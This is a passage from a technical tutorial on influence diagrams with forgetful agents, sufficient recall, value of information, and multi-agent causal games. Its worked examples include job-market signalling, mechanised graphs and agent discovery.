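The best policy is to choose 1 both times, for a utility of 2. But suppose the agent currently chooses 0 both times and looks for improvements by changing one decision rule at a time. Changing either rule alone lowers the utility from 1 to 0, so the agent keeps its current policy, which gets half the utility of the best one. *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) calls this kind of policy a **local maximum**. A **global maximum** is a policy that no other policy beats.

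Here the agent could try all four combinations, but this quickly becomes impractical with more decisions or more observed variables. A decision with two options, based on three yes-or-no variables, has 2⁸ = 256 deterministic rules, so ten such decisions have 256¹⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴. There is probably no fast method that works in general either. Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, even for graphs with a simple, nearly tree-like structure and variables with few values.

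### Perfect recall

The traditional way to avoid the problem is to assume that the agent never forgets. An agent has **perfect recall** if it remembers all its past decisions and observations. In a diagram, this means that each decision has information links from every earlier decision and from everything the agent observed at that decision:

$$\mathbf{Pa}_{D_i}\cup\{D_i\}\subseteq\mathbf{Pa}_{D_j}\quad\text{whenever } i<j$$

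Many older papers assume perfect recall without drawing the information links it implies. Lauritzen and Nilsson instead introduced the limited memory influence diagram, or LIMID, in which an agent making a decision knows only the variables with arrows into that decision. Causal influence diagrams follow the same convention.

In the example, perfect recall requires a link from D₁ to D₂, so the agent knows D₁ when it chooses D₂ and can work backwards. If D₁ = 1, it should choose D₂ = 1, which gives a utility of 2 instead of 0. If D₁ = 0, it should choose D₂ = 0, which gives 1 instead of 0. The agent should therefore start with D₁ = 1, which leads to a utility of 2 rather than 1.

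The drawback is how much the agent must remember. If an agent makes one yes-or-no observation and one yes-or-no decision at each of 20 steps, its last decision rule must cover 2³⁹ possible histories (about 550 billion). Most of that history may be useless, so a condition that requires the agent to remember only what matters would be better.

### Strategic relevance

Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, provide the concept needed for this. A decision D′ is **strategically relevant** to D if the agent needs to know the decision rule at D′ in order to pick the best rule at D. Their graphical test for it is called **s-reachability**:

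1. Give D′ an extra parent, $\hat{D}'$, which represents the choice of decision rule at D′.
2. Find the agent's utility nodes downstream of D, written $\mathbf{U}_D$.
3. Check whether D and its parents d-separate $\hat{D}'$ from those utility nodes. If they don't, D′ is s-reachable from D:

$$\hat{D}'\not\perp\mathbf{U}_D\mid\mathbf{Pa}_D\cup\{D\}$$

As with the other graphical tests, a negative result means that the decision rule at D′ is irrelevant to D for every choice of parameters, but a positive result means only that it is relevant for at least one.

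The test gives these results for the example:

| | Is D₁'s rule relevant to D₂? | Is D₂'s rule relevant to D₁? |
|---|---|---|
| No link | Yes. The path $\hat{D}_1$ → D₁ → U is open. | Yes. The path $\hat{D}_2$ → D₂ → U is open. |
| Link from D₁ to D₂ | No. D₂ observes D₁, which blocks every path. | Yes. The path $\hat{D}_2$ → D₂ → U is still open. |

With the link from D₁ to D₂, the agent can see at D₂ what it chose at D₁, so the rule that led to that choice no longer matters. At D₁, the agent still has to predict how it will respond at D₂.

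### Sufficient recall

The relevance graph has one node for each decision and an arrow from D′ to D if D′ is relevant to D. (Koller and Milch originally drew these arrows the other way round.) *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) defines an agent as having **sufficient recall** if the relevance graph of its own decisions has no cycles. Without the link, the example has a cycle because arrows run in both directions between D₁ and D₂. Adding the link leaves only the arrow from D₂ to D₁.

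Perfect recall implies sufficient recall. A path from $\hat{D}_1$ has to go through D₁, and then either forwards to something D₁ affects or backwards to something the agent observed at D₁. With perfect recall, the agent observes both D₁ and everything it saw at D₁ when it makes a later decision. Observing D₁ blocks the forward paths, and observing what it saw at D₁ blocks the backward ones. No earlier rule is therefore relevant to a later decision, so there can't be a cycle.

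The reverse isn't true, and the standard counterexample is a Markov decision process whose agent sees only the current state. With two steps, the arrows are:

- state 1 → action 1, and state 2 → action 2 (the information links)
- state 1 → state 2, and action 1 → state 2
- state 1 → reward 1, and action 1 → reward 1
- state 2 → reward 2, and action 2 → reward 2

This agent doesn't have perfect recall, because it has forgotten the first state and its first action by the time it chooses its second. But the only utility downstream of action 2 is reward 2, whose only parents are state 2 and action 2. The test conditions on both, so every path into reward 2 is blocked and the rule for action 1 is irrelevant to action 2. The rule for action 2 is relevant to action 1, because a good first action depends on what the agent will do next. The relevance graph has one arrow and no cycle, so the agent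 has sufficient recall. The same argument works for any number of steps.

Small changes to the problem can break this. If the agent sees only a noisy reading of state 2, the path from action 1 through state 2 to reward 2 is open. Knowing the first rule then helps the agent interpret the reading, and the relevance graph has a cycle.

The same thing can happen in the earlier example with two boxes, one of which pays 1 every time. Suppose the agent remembers whether its first box paid but not which box it opened. If its rule was to start with the left box, it should choose left again after a payment and right otherwise. If its rule was to start with the right box, it should do the opposite. The best rule for each choice depends on the rule for the other, so the agent lacks sufficient recall unless the diagram has a link from the first choice to the second.

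### Optimising one decision at a time

With sufficient recall, the agent can optimise its decisions one by one and still reach the best overall policy. It first finds the best rule for a decision to which no other decision is relevant. That decision then becomes a chance node, with the rule as its probability table, and the agent moves on to the next decision in the relevance graph. In a Markov decision process, this is the familiar method of solving the last step first.

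Even with perfect recall, the agent can still get stuck at a utility of 1. Suppose D₂ observes D₁, but the agent's current policy sets D₁ = 0 and sets D₂ = 0 whatever the value of D₁. Because D₁ is never 1, changing how D₂ responds to a 1 doesn't change the utility, so "always 0" counts as a best rule for D₂. Given that rule, D₁ = 0 is also best.

Lauritzen and Nilsson avoid this by starting with a policy that picks each option with equal probability. D₂ then sees both values of D₁, so its best rule is to copy D₁. They also point out that Zhang and colleagues overlooked this problem in an earlier paper, which makes two of its results inaccurate.

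Without sufficient recall, starting at random doesn't always work. It works in the original example without the link. If D₁ is a coin flip, D₂ = 1 has an expected utility of 1 and D₂ = 0 has 0.5, so the agent picks D₂ = 1 and then sets D₁ to match. But if the utility of D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1 were −2 instead of 0, D₂ = 1 would have an expected utility of 0. An agent that updated D₂ first would then pick D₂ = 0 and end up with a utility of 1 instead of 2.

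Lauritzen and Nilsson's example is a farmer who sells a pig after four months. A healthy pig fetches 1,000 kroner and a diseased one 300. In each of the first three months, a vet runs an imperfect test and the farmer decides whether to pay 100 kroner for an injection. The farmer keeps no records, so he knows only the current test result. He can't directly see the pig's current health, which earlier injections affect. This makes the problem the noisy version of a Markov decision process, so he doesn't have sufficient recall.

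Injecting at random has an expected value of 644 kroner. Changing the third month's rule to "inject if the test is positive" raises this to 667, and doing the same in the second month raises it to 690. Never injecting in the first month raises it to 727, and after that no single change helps. Checking all 64 deterministic policies confirms that this one is the best.

In a larger problem, nobody could check every policy. Lauritzen and Nilsson therefore suggest adding information links until optimising one decision at a time is guaranteed to work. If the farmer could also see last month's true health, test result and injection, his best policy would be worth 732 kroner. Extra information can't lower the value of the best policy, so the policy worth 727 must be within 5 kroner of the best one without records. Remembering all the earlier tests and injections would raise the value only from 727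 to 729.

Existing software can't always solve influence diagrams with forgetful agents. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) reports that one solver assumes perfect recall and that another may miss the global maximum in some limited memory diagrams.

### Is solubility the same thing?

Lauritzen and Nilsson define their own condition, solubility, for when optimising one decision at a time works. They call a decision D **extremal** if D and its parents d-separate the utilities downstream of D from all the other decisions and everything the agent observes when making them. A diagram is **soluble** if its decisions can be ordered so that each is extremal once the later ones have become chance nodes.

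van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, treat "soluble" and "sufficient recall" as two names for the same condition. They define solubility by adding a parent $\Pi^i$ to each decision $D^i$ and requiring an order in which, for every i,

$$\Pi^{<i}\perp\mathbf{U}(D^i)\mid\mathbf{Pa}(D^i)\cup\{D^i\}$$

Here $\Pi^{<i}$ contains the added parents of the earlier decisions, and $\mathbf{U}(D^i)$ contains the utilities downstream of $D^i$. This condition is equivalent to sufficient recall because such an order exists exactly when the relevance graph is acyclic.

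However, the 2001 definition is stricter. It requires d-separation from the earlier decisions and observations themselves, and not just from the added parents. Suppose a health program recommends a diet and a bedtime:

- It sees the user's step count when it picks the diet, and their heart rate when it picks the bedtime.
- One utility depends on the diet, the step count and the heart rate.
- The other depends on the bedtime, the step count and the heart rate.

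Neither decision is extremal, because each one's utility depends directly on something the program observes only at the other decision. The diagram is therefore not soluble in the 2001 sense. But the diet has no effect on the bedtime's utility or on anything the program observes when it chooses the bedtime, and the same is true in reverse. Neither rule is relevant to the other, so the relevance graph has no arrows and the program has sufficient recall. It can safely optimise each rule separately.

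So solubility in the 2001 sense implies sufficient recall, but the reverse does not hold. The two conditions are equivalent if there is a single utility node and every decision can affect it. The results below use the 2022 version unless stated otherwise.

### The value of information with several decisions

With several decisions, the value of information works as before, except that the agent can adjust all its decision rules to make up for a missing link. The test for nonrequisite links is unchanged.

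With several decisions, removing one nonrequisite link can make another nonrequisite. Suppose the agent in the coordination example sees the same coin toss before each decision and also observes D₁ before choosing D₂. The coin doesn't directly affect the utility. At first, the coin is requisite for D₁ because of the path coin → D₂ → U. But it is nonrequisite for D₂, because the agent already knows D₁ when making that decision. Once the link from the coin to D₂ is removed, the coin is connected to the utility only through D₁, so the link from the coin to D₁ can be removed too.

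This repeated pruning comes from *Evaluating Influence Diagrams Using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2000). The order in which links are removed does not affect the final diagram, and every removed link has zero value of information, whatever the probabilities and utilities.

The harder question is whether every remaining link is valuable for *some* choice of numbers. Nielsen and Jensen tried to prove a result like this in 1999, but van Merwijk and colleagues point out that their proof assumes that d-connected information must be valuable. Their own theorem fills the gap:

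In a soluble diagram with a link from a chance node X to a decision D, X has positive value of information for D in some model if and only if the pruning does not remove the link.

Proving the "if" direction requires a suitable model for each surviving link. The construction for a single decision makes the agent match a random bit that it can learn only through the link. This can fail when there is a second decision, because the agent may be able to wait and match the bit then.

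Suppose somebody tosses a coin to choose one of two sealed files. In the morning, a program orders one of the files, and in the afternoon it reports a file number. It scores 1 if it reports the number of the chosen file. If the program sees the result of the toss both in the morning and in the afternoon, the morning observation is worthless, because the program can order either file and still report the right number.

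Now suppose each file contains a random 0 or 1, and the program reads the file it ordered before making its report. It must report a file number and that file's contents, and it scores a second point if the contents are right. If the program sees the coin in the morning, it orders the file picked by the coin and scores 2. Otherwise, it orders the right file only half the time. When it has the wrong file, its best option is to report the right number and guess the contents, for an expected score of 1.5. Its average without the morning observation is then 1.75, so seeing the coin in the morning is worth 0.25.

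The second point gives the program an incentive to report the file it has read, which makes the morning choice matter. The general proof uses the same idea. Van Merwijk and colleagues find a set of paths by which each observation could be useful, which they call a **system**. If one of these paths goes through another decision, they give that decision its own system, so the systems form a tree. They then copy nodes to stop the systems from interfering with each other, and show that any value of information in the enlarged diagram carries over to the original. Finally, they solve the decisions from last to first, which requires solubility.

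They apply the theorem to an AI that sees only a human's suggested action at each step, and conclude that every suggestion can have positive value of information. This example seems to fall outside their theorem. The AI's first action affects a state that it can't observe, and that state affects later rewards, so the AI's decision rules are relevant to each other and the diagram isn't soluble. The conclusion is still correct, because we can choose a model where only one step's action and reward matter, which reduces the problem to a single decision.

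The theorem also excludes links from past decisions, because such a link can be requisite without having value of information. In the coordination example, the link from D₁ to D₂ is requisite because D₁ affects the utility directly. But although remembering D₁ makes the best policy easier to find, the best achievable utility is 2 with or without the link, because the agent can plan in advance to choose 1 both times.

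### When forgetting matters

Remembering a past decision can be valuable if the agent has forgotten the reason for it. Suppose the fitness program sees whether a user is active, recommends a high- or low-calorie breakfast, and later recommends a dinner. At dinner it remembers only what it recommended for breakfast. It scores 1 if the dinner matches the user's activity, and the breakfast itself has no effect on the score. The arrows are:

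- activity → breakfast → dinner → score
- activity → score

The program can use its breakfast recommendation to record whether the user is active. It recommends a high-calorie breakfast only to active users, then copies that recommendation at dinner, which always scores 1. Without the link from breakfast to dinner, the program has to guess at dinner and scores 0.5 on average.

The graph and the numbers come from Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. The graph isn't soluble, because the program can't interpret the breakfast without the rule it used in the morning, and the best morning rule depends on how it will interpret the breakfast. A program that recommended *low*-calorie breakfasts to active users and reversed its dinner rule would also score 1, but combining the morning rule from one program with the dinner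 rule from the other would score 0.

Before this paper, there was no general test for whether the link from breakfast to dinner might be valuable. The 2022 theorem doesn't apply to insoluble diagrams or to past decisions. A 2020 criterion by Lee and Bareinboim identifies some useless observations in insoluble diagrams, but its conditions aren't met in this example, and nobody knew whether all of them were necessary.

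Carey and colleagues prove a partial result for diagrams with one outcome, Y. Every observation at every decision has positive value of information in at least one model if three conditions hold throughout the diagram:

- **A.** Every decision can affect Y.
- **B.** Every observation is requisite.
- **C.** For every decision X and observation Z of X, a new parent $\pi_X$ of X is d-connected to Y even given the rest of what the agent decides and observes:

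$$\pi_X\not\perp Y\mid\big\lceil(\mathbf{X}\cup\mathbf{C}_{\mathbf{X}\setminus\{Z\}})\setminus\{Z\}\big\rceil$$

In this formula, **X** is the set of all decisions, and **C** contains the observations of every decision other than Z, or of every decision if Z is a chance node. The brackets $\lceil\ \rceil$ add any decision whose observations are all already in the set, because a deterministic rule would then fix its value.

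Condition C distinguishes the two examples of remembering a past decision. In the coordination example, D₁ has no observations, so the brackets add it to the set, which blocks the path. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, which is right because the link has no value. In the other example, the breakfast depends on the user's activity, which isn't in the set when Z is the breakfast, so the path $\pi$ → dinner ← breakfast ← activity → score stays open.

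The proof builds a model as in the soluble case, but another decision might pass on the information that the link was meant to supply. Suppose the agent observes a random bit Z and a clue W at its first decision, and chooses a message. At its second decision, it observes the message and Z, and has to name a hidden bit that can be worked out from Z and W together. The agent can work out the bit at the first decision and send it as the message, so it doesn't need to observe Z at the second.

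The solution is to limit how much the message can carry. Let there be two hidden bits, and let Z determine which of them W equals. The second decision has to give a position and the bit at that position, but the message can carry only one bit. If the second decision sees Z, the message can supply W and the answer is always right. Otherwise, the best possible success rate is 75%. The full proof uses the same idea with much longer strings of hidden bits.

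The theorem shows that one of Lee and Bareinboim's requirements is necessary for a wide class of graphs. Carey and colleagues leave open whether the whole criterion is complete, and for some diagrams neither result determines whether an observation could be valuable. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) studies imperfect recall in decision trees instead of diagrams. It includes agents that can face the same decision twice without realising it, and it measures the value of information as a ratio of scores rather than a difference.

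### Other incentives

The results for several decisions cover only value of information. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues analysed value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives only for single decisions, and Van Merwijk and colleagues leave the case of several decisions to future work.

A modeller can still analyse one decision at a time by fixing the rules for the others and turning them into chance nodes. With sufficient recall, the natural choice is to fix later decisions at their best rules, because these don't depend on the rules for earlier decisions. Without it, the answer may depend on which rule the modeller fixes. In the breakfast example, if the dinner rule is to copy the breakfast, the program has an instrumental control incentive on dinner, because its choice of breakfast determines whether the dinner suits the user. If the rule is to recommend a low-calorie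 dinner to everyone, the breakfast has no effect on dinner and the incentive disappears.

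## Several agents: causal games and mechanised graphs

In a diagram with one agent, other people's behaviour is a chance node with a fixed probability table. This works only if they behave the same way whatever happens. A firm that hires only graduates, for example, would probably reconsider if everyone stopped going to university. To predict what it would do, the modeller has to make the firm's hiring a decision too and give the firm its own payoff.

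### Multi-agent influence diagrams

Koller and Milch introduced the **multi-agent influence diagram** (MAID) for problems like this. It has a set of agents, and each decision node and utility node belongs to one of them. Chance nodes belong to no agent. As before, every node except the decisions has a probability table.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job-market game. A worker is hard-working with probability p and lazy otherwise. Workers know their own temperament and decide whether to go to university. A firm then sees whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. The arrows are:

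- temperament → university → job offer (the information links)
- temperament, university and job offer → worker's payoff
- temperament and job offer → firm's payoff

Getting the job gives the worker a payoff of 5. Going to university lowers the worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, and −1 for rejecting a hard worker. A degree has no direct effect on the firm's payoff, so it matters to the firm only as evidence of the worker's temperament.

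With several agents, "optimal policy" has no meaning until we know what the others are doing. The usual replacement is a **Nash equilibrium**, a set of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own:

$$V^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\;\geq\;V^i(\rho,\pi^{-i})\quad\text{for every agent } i\text{ and every policy }\rho\text{ open to it}$$

Here $V^i$ is the expected sum of agent i's utility nodes, and $\pi^{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies.

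### Causal games

A **causal game** is a MAID whose arrows are causal, so any set of policies turns it into a causal Bayesian network. A **structural causal game** also has noise variables, and it becomes a structural causal model once every agent has picked a deterministic rule for each decision. These definitions complete a grid:

| | No agents | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Association** | Bayesian network | Influence diagram | Multi-agent influence diagram |
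| **Intervention** | Causal Bayesian network | Causal influence diagram | Causal game |
| **Counterfactuals** | Structural causal model | Structural causal influence model | Structural causal game |

Each step down the grid adds assumptions, so every structural causal game is a causal game, and every causal game is a MAID. Each step to the right allows more agents, so a causal influence diagram is a causal game with one agent. Placing MAIDs in the top row is a slight simplification. Hammond and colleagues say that MAIDs technically lie between the first two levels, because making a decision already works like an intervention.

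### When an equilibrium exists

John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if agents can randomise over whole policies. But in a MAID, agents normally randomise separately at each decision, so an equilibrium may not exist.

Suppose a player hides two coins, each under a left or a right cup, and forgets where she put the first before she hides the second. Her opponent picks a cup without having seen where either coin went. She wins a point from him if both coins are under the same cup and he picked the other one. Whatever his policy, her best response is to put both coins under one particular cup every time. His best response is then to pick that cup, so she should switch to the other one, and the cycle never ends.

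She could avoid this by tossing a third coin at the start and letting it determine both hiding places, but this requires her to coordinate two decisions that she makes separately. Remembering her first choice would also be enough, since she could pick the first cup at random and then use the same one again.

An equilibrium with separate randomisation always exists if every agent has sufficient recall, a general result that Hammond and colleagues credit to Koller and Milch. The job-market game meets this condition because each agent makes only one decision.

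### The job market at p = 0.5

If the firm thinks that an applicant is hard-working with probability r, hiring is worth 3r − 2(1 − r) = 5r − 2 and rejecting is worth −r. It should therefore hire if r is above 1/3, and it is indifferent at exactly 1/3. With p = 0.5, Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium:

| Equilibrium | Worker | Firm's rule for graduates | Firm's rule for non-graduates | Worker's average payoff |
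|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attends | Never goes | Hire with any probability | Hire | 5 |
| Some attend | Goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hire | Hire 80% of the time | 4 |
| Everybody attends | Always goes | Hire | Hire with any probability up to 60% | 3.5 |

If the firm rejects all non-graduates, a lazy worker gets 5 − 2 = 3 by attending and 0 by not attending, so even lazy workers attend. When everybody attends, a degree is no evidence of hard work. The firm has no reason to change its rule for non-graduates, because it never meets any.

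In the "some attend" equilibrium, a quarter of workers are hard-working graduates, a quarter are hard-working non-graduates and half are lazy non-graduates. One in three non-graduates is therefore hard-working, the proportion at which the firm is willing to randomise. Hard-working people get a payoff of 4 whether or not they attend.

The firm's expected payoff is 0.5 in all three. It would get the same by hiring everybody without looking at their education, so it gains nothing from seeing degrees here, even though the practice lowers the worker's payoff by up to 1.5.

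Hammond and colleagues point out that the value of information is never negative for a single agent, but can be negative for an agent in a game if the other agents know that it has the information. Suppose a raffle ticket costs 6, has a 50% chance of paying 10, and gives the buyer enjoyment worth 2. The buyer and the seller each gain 1 on average. If everyone knows that the buyer has already seen the draw, the seller expects to sell only winning tickets, at a loss of 4 each. The seller therefore offers none, and the buyer's gain falls from 1 to 0.

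### Mechanised graphs

The firm's hiring rule depends on which workers go to university, but the ordinary diagram doesn't show this. The arrow from university to job offer means only that the firm sees a worker's education before deciding whether to offer that worker a job. A **mechanised graph** adds the missing dependencies.

Every node gets an extra parent, its **mechanism variable**. For a decision D, this is a decision-rule variable $\Pi_D$, whose value is the whole rule the agent uses at D. For any other node V, it is a parameter variable $\Theta_V$, whose value is V's probability table. The original nodes are called object-level variables.

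The new graph also has arrows from mechanism variables into decision-rule variables. These show what an agent takes into account when it selects a rule. In the job-market game they are:

- into the worker's rule: the distribution of temperament, the worker's payoff table and the firm's rule
- into the firm's rule: the distribution of temperament, the firm's payoff table and the worker's rule

The two rules depend on each other, which makes a cycle. Mechanised graphs allow cycles between mechanism variables but not between object-level variables. There may be several solutions or none, as with the equilibria of a game.

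The graph also needs a description of how agents choose. Hammond and colleagues give each decision a **rationality relation** $r_D$, which takes the values of the mechanisms that the agent considers and returns the set of rules it might pick. The set must contain at least one rule, and it can contain more if the agent is indifferent. For an agent i that plays a best response at D, the relation is

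$$r_D(\mathbf{pa}_{\Pi_D})=\arg\max_{\rho}\,V^i(\rho,\pi_{-D})$$

where $\rho$ ranges over the possible rules for D, and $\pi_{-D}$ contains all the other decision rules, including the agent's own. A set of policies that satisfies every relation is a **rational outcome**. If each agent makes one decision, the rational outcomes under best responses are exactly the Nash equilibria.

With several decisions per agent, this relation is weaker than the Nash condition, because it covers changes to only one rule at a time. In the game with the cups, suppose everybody always picks at random. The player with the coins then wins a quarter of the time, and changing either of her rules alone makes no difference, so this is a rational outcome. But it isn't an equilibrium, because she could win half the time by changing both rules together. This is the same problem as the local maxima in the previous section.

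Other relations can describe the nearly optimal agents mentioned earlier, or agents that are more careful than the Nash condition requires. In one of Hammond and colleagues' examples, a warehouse robot can move quickly, which risks breaking things, or slowly, which doesn't. A second robot sees this choice and decides whether to patrol for broken items, which lowers its own utility by 1. In one Nash equilibrium, the first robot moves quickly and the second patrols whatever the first one does. Patrolling after a slow delivery would be pointless, but the second robot never has to do it, so including it in the rule doesn't lower the robot's utility. A **subgame perfect equilibrium** rules this out by requiring a best response in every part of the game that can be solved independently of the rest, including parts that the agents don't reach.

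### Which mechanisms matter

A mechanism is **relevant** to a decision rule, given some rationality relations, if changing that mechanism alone can change the set of rules the agent might pick. This extends the earlier notion of strategic relevance, which covered only decision rules, to the probability tables of chance and utility nodes.

For best responses, Hammond and colleagues prove a graphical test. Take the graph with all the mechanism variables but no arrows between them. If the agent has a utility node downstream of D, the mechanism $\mathsf{M}_V$ of another node V is relevant to $\Pi_D$ when at least one of these holds:

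$$\mathsf{M}_V\not\perp\mathbf{U}_D\mid\mathbf{Pa}_D\cup\{D\}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathsf{M}_V\not\perp\mathbf{Pa}_D$$

The first condition is s-reachability, applied to any mechanism. The second adds anything that affects how likely the agent is to make a particular observation.

The two conditions give different answers on whether the distribution of temperament matters to the worker. The worker already knows their own temperament, so the first condition isn't met. But suppose every worker is hard-working. Then the action the rule assigns to a lazy worker has no effect on the expected payoff, so more rules count as best responses. The distribution is therefore relevant under ordinary best responses, but not if the worker must choose sensibly in every situation.

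The firm's payoff table has no arrow into the worker's rule because it affects what the worker should do only by changing the firm's rule. Once the firm's rule is fixed, the worker doesn't need to know the firm's payoffs.

### Interventions before and after policies are chosen

Suppose everybody attends university and the firm hires only graduates. A government then keeps everyone out of university. As with the faulty trackers earlier, the effect of this intervention depends on whether it is post-policy or pre-policy.

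If the intervention is **post-policy**, the firm has already fixed its hiring rule and doesn't find out about the intervention. The modeller sets the university decision to "no", which cuts the arrow from temperament to that decision. The firm sees only non-graduates and rejects them all, so every worker gets a payoff of 0.

If the intervention is **pre-policy**, the firm knows about it before choosing a rule. The modeller sets the worker's decision *rule* to "never go" instead. The worker's rule has an arrow into the firm's rule, so the firm works out a new best response. Half of non-graduates are now hard-working, which is well above one third, so the firm hires them all and every worker gets 5.

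The difference is what the agents know, not the order of events in the game. The terms also cover changes to other mechanisms, such as the cost of university.

The post-policy answer depends on which equilibrium the agents were in. The table gives the worker's average payoff for this intervention and two others. In the lottery, a fair coin decides whether each worker goes to university.

| Intervention | Firm can't adapt: nobody attended | Firm can't adapt: some attended | Firm can't adapt: everybody attended | Firm adapts |
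|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone out | 5 | 4 | 0 to 3 | 5 |
| Send everyone | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Lottery | 1.75 to 4.25 | 3.75 | 1.75 to 3.25 | 4.25 |

The ranges arise because an equilibrium does not fix every part of the firm's rule. If everybody previously attended university, for instance, the firm might hire non-graduates with any probability up to 60%, so workers kept out of university get between 0 and 3.

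Nothing in the model selects one equilibrium, so Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a causal question as a *set*, with one value for each rational outcome of the game after the intervention:

$$\Pr^{\mathcal{R}}(\mathbf{x}_{\mathcal{I}})=\{\Pr^{\pi}(\mathbf{x}_{\mathcal{I}})\}_{\pi\in\mathcal{R}(\mathsf{m}\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{I}})}$$

A pre-policy intervention can change the set of rational outcomes, while a purely post-policy one does not. We can then look for claims that hold in every equilibrium. In this game, keeping workers out of university never benefits them if the firm can't adapt, and never harms them if it can. Alternatively, we can report the highest and lowest values across the equilibria, or assign probabilities to the equilibria and take an average.

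Observing a rule also differs from imposing it. Workers don't follow the lottery rule in any equilibrium, so their payoff given that they follow it is undefined. If the lottery is imposed, they get 4.25, because a degree no longer reveals anything and the firm hires everyone.

Some answers in the original paper omit possible values. Hammond and colleagues list only −1.5 and 3.5 for sending everyone to university without the firm's knowledge. Every value in between is also possible, because the firm can hire graduates with any probability in their "nobody attends" equilibrium.

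The counterfactual example has a similar problem. It concerns how well off a worker who didn't go to university would have been if they had gone, with the firm's rule unchanged, and gives 3.5 as the only answer. In the "nobody attends" equilibrium, the answer is again anything from −1.5 to 3.5. In the "some attend" equilibrium, a non-graduate is lazy with probability 2/3, so university would have subtracted an average of 5/3 from their payoff, leaving about 3.33. These slips don't affect the definitions, but they show how easy it is to miss equilibria even in a game with two decisions.

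Counterfactuals in games also require extra modelling choices. Many functions can produce the same randomised rule, so the modeller must decide what an agent's random choice in one situation reveals about its choice in another. Hammond and colleagues assume it reveals nothing. If the agents can adapt, the modeller must also decide how much of the old equilibrium carries over. Hammond and colleagues take the simplest option and solve for all the decision rules again.

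### A ban on loyalty penalties

British home insurers used to charge renewing customers more than new ones, and Hammond and colleagues apply the method to the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) proposal to ban this. The insurers would know about the ban when they set prices, so it is a pre-policy intervention on their pricing rules.

The model has two insurers, one of which starts with 60% of the customers. Cover costs £206 to supply and is worth £296 to a customer. Switching costs savvy customers £38, and the remaining 28% of customers never switch. Before the ban, new customers pay £206 and renewing ones pay £244. After it, the larger insurer charges everyone £288 and the smaller one £250. Customers' average benefit falls from £52 to about £23, although the FCA expected them to gain. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, both insurers charge £224 and customers end up better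 off than before the ban.

However, the prices after the ban don't seem to be an equilibrium of the model as described. The £38 price gap leaves the larger insurer's savvy customers indifferent between staying and switching. If they stay, the smaller insurer would gain by cutting its price by £1 to attract them, and if they switch, the larger one would gain by making the same cut to keep them. The example shows well how to state a policy question precisely, but I wouldn't rely on its figures.

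### Interventions that only some agents know about

In practice, some agents can often see an intervention that others cannot. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) lets each agent choose its decision rules in response to the interventions it can see.

Suppose again that everybody attends university and the firm hires only graduates. The course then gets harder, so that attending lowers a lazy worker's utility by 6 instead of 2.

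- If nobody notices in time, lazy workers still go and end up with −1. The average payoff is 1.5.
- If only the workers notice, lazy ones stay out, fail to get a job and end up with 0. The average is 2.
- If the firm notices too, both sides choose their rules afresh. The average is 2, 4 or 5, depending on the equilibrium.

Mishra and colleagues build all such changes from four basic operations: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism variable, adding an object-level variable and removing one. They prove that each of these is a valid intervention and that any valid intervention is some combination of them. (The list isn't minimal. As they point out, removing a variable and adding a new one does the same job as fixing it.)

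Causal games have also been used to study commitment, where an agent gains an advantage by binding itself to a policy before the game starts. In the job market example, workers get 3.5 on average in the equilibrium where everybody attends university. If they could credibly commit to not attending, the firm would hire them anyway and they would get 5.

### Games with incomplete information

The job-market game contains some private information, since only the worker knows their temperament. But both sides know the probability of each temperament and all the payoffs. Hammond and colleagues assume this throughout, and say that relaxing it would bring complications they don't address.

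Vonk and colleagues distinguish *imperfect* information, uncertainty about what has happened in a game, from *incomplete* information, uncertainty about the game itself. The standard tool for incomplete information is the Bayesian game, in which each player has a type that only that player knows and that can affect everyone's payoffs. A shared prior gives the probability of each combination of types, and players use their own type to update their beliefs about the others. In Vonk and colleagues' deterrence example, the adversary may or may not be protected against retaliation, and the defender doesn't know which.

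An ordinary causal game can represent this by making the type a chance node that only one agent observes, as with temperament. It can't represent agents who disagree about the prior. If the firm wrongly believes that only 10% of workers are hard-working, and the workers know this, no single probability table for temperament can match both sides' beliefs. Uncertainty about the arrows requires something like the causal Bayesian game described earlier, which has several graphs instead of one.

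### Which nodes are decisions?

All these definitions assume that the modeller has already labelled some nodes as decisions. This is easy for a worker and a firm, but less so for a thermostat or a machine learning system with several interacting parts. In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose a test. Roughly, something is an agent if it would change its policy when the consequences of its actions changed.

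A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water well, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat on its own isn't an agent either, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count as an agent. The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. A trained policy with frozen parameters generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but training with that change in place would have produced a different policy.

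Their simplest example is a mouse between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. The arrows are:

- choice → position → cheese

If the cheese is usually on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start choosing left. It will also switch if the floor becomes so icy that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. The mouse's decision rule therefore responds to the mechanisms of both position and cheese, which makes the choice a decision node.

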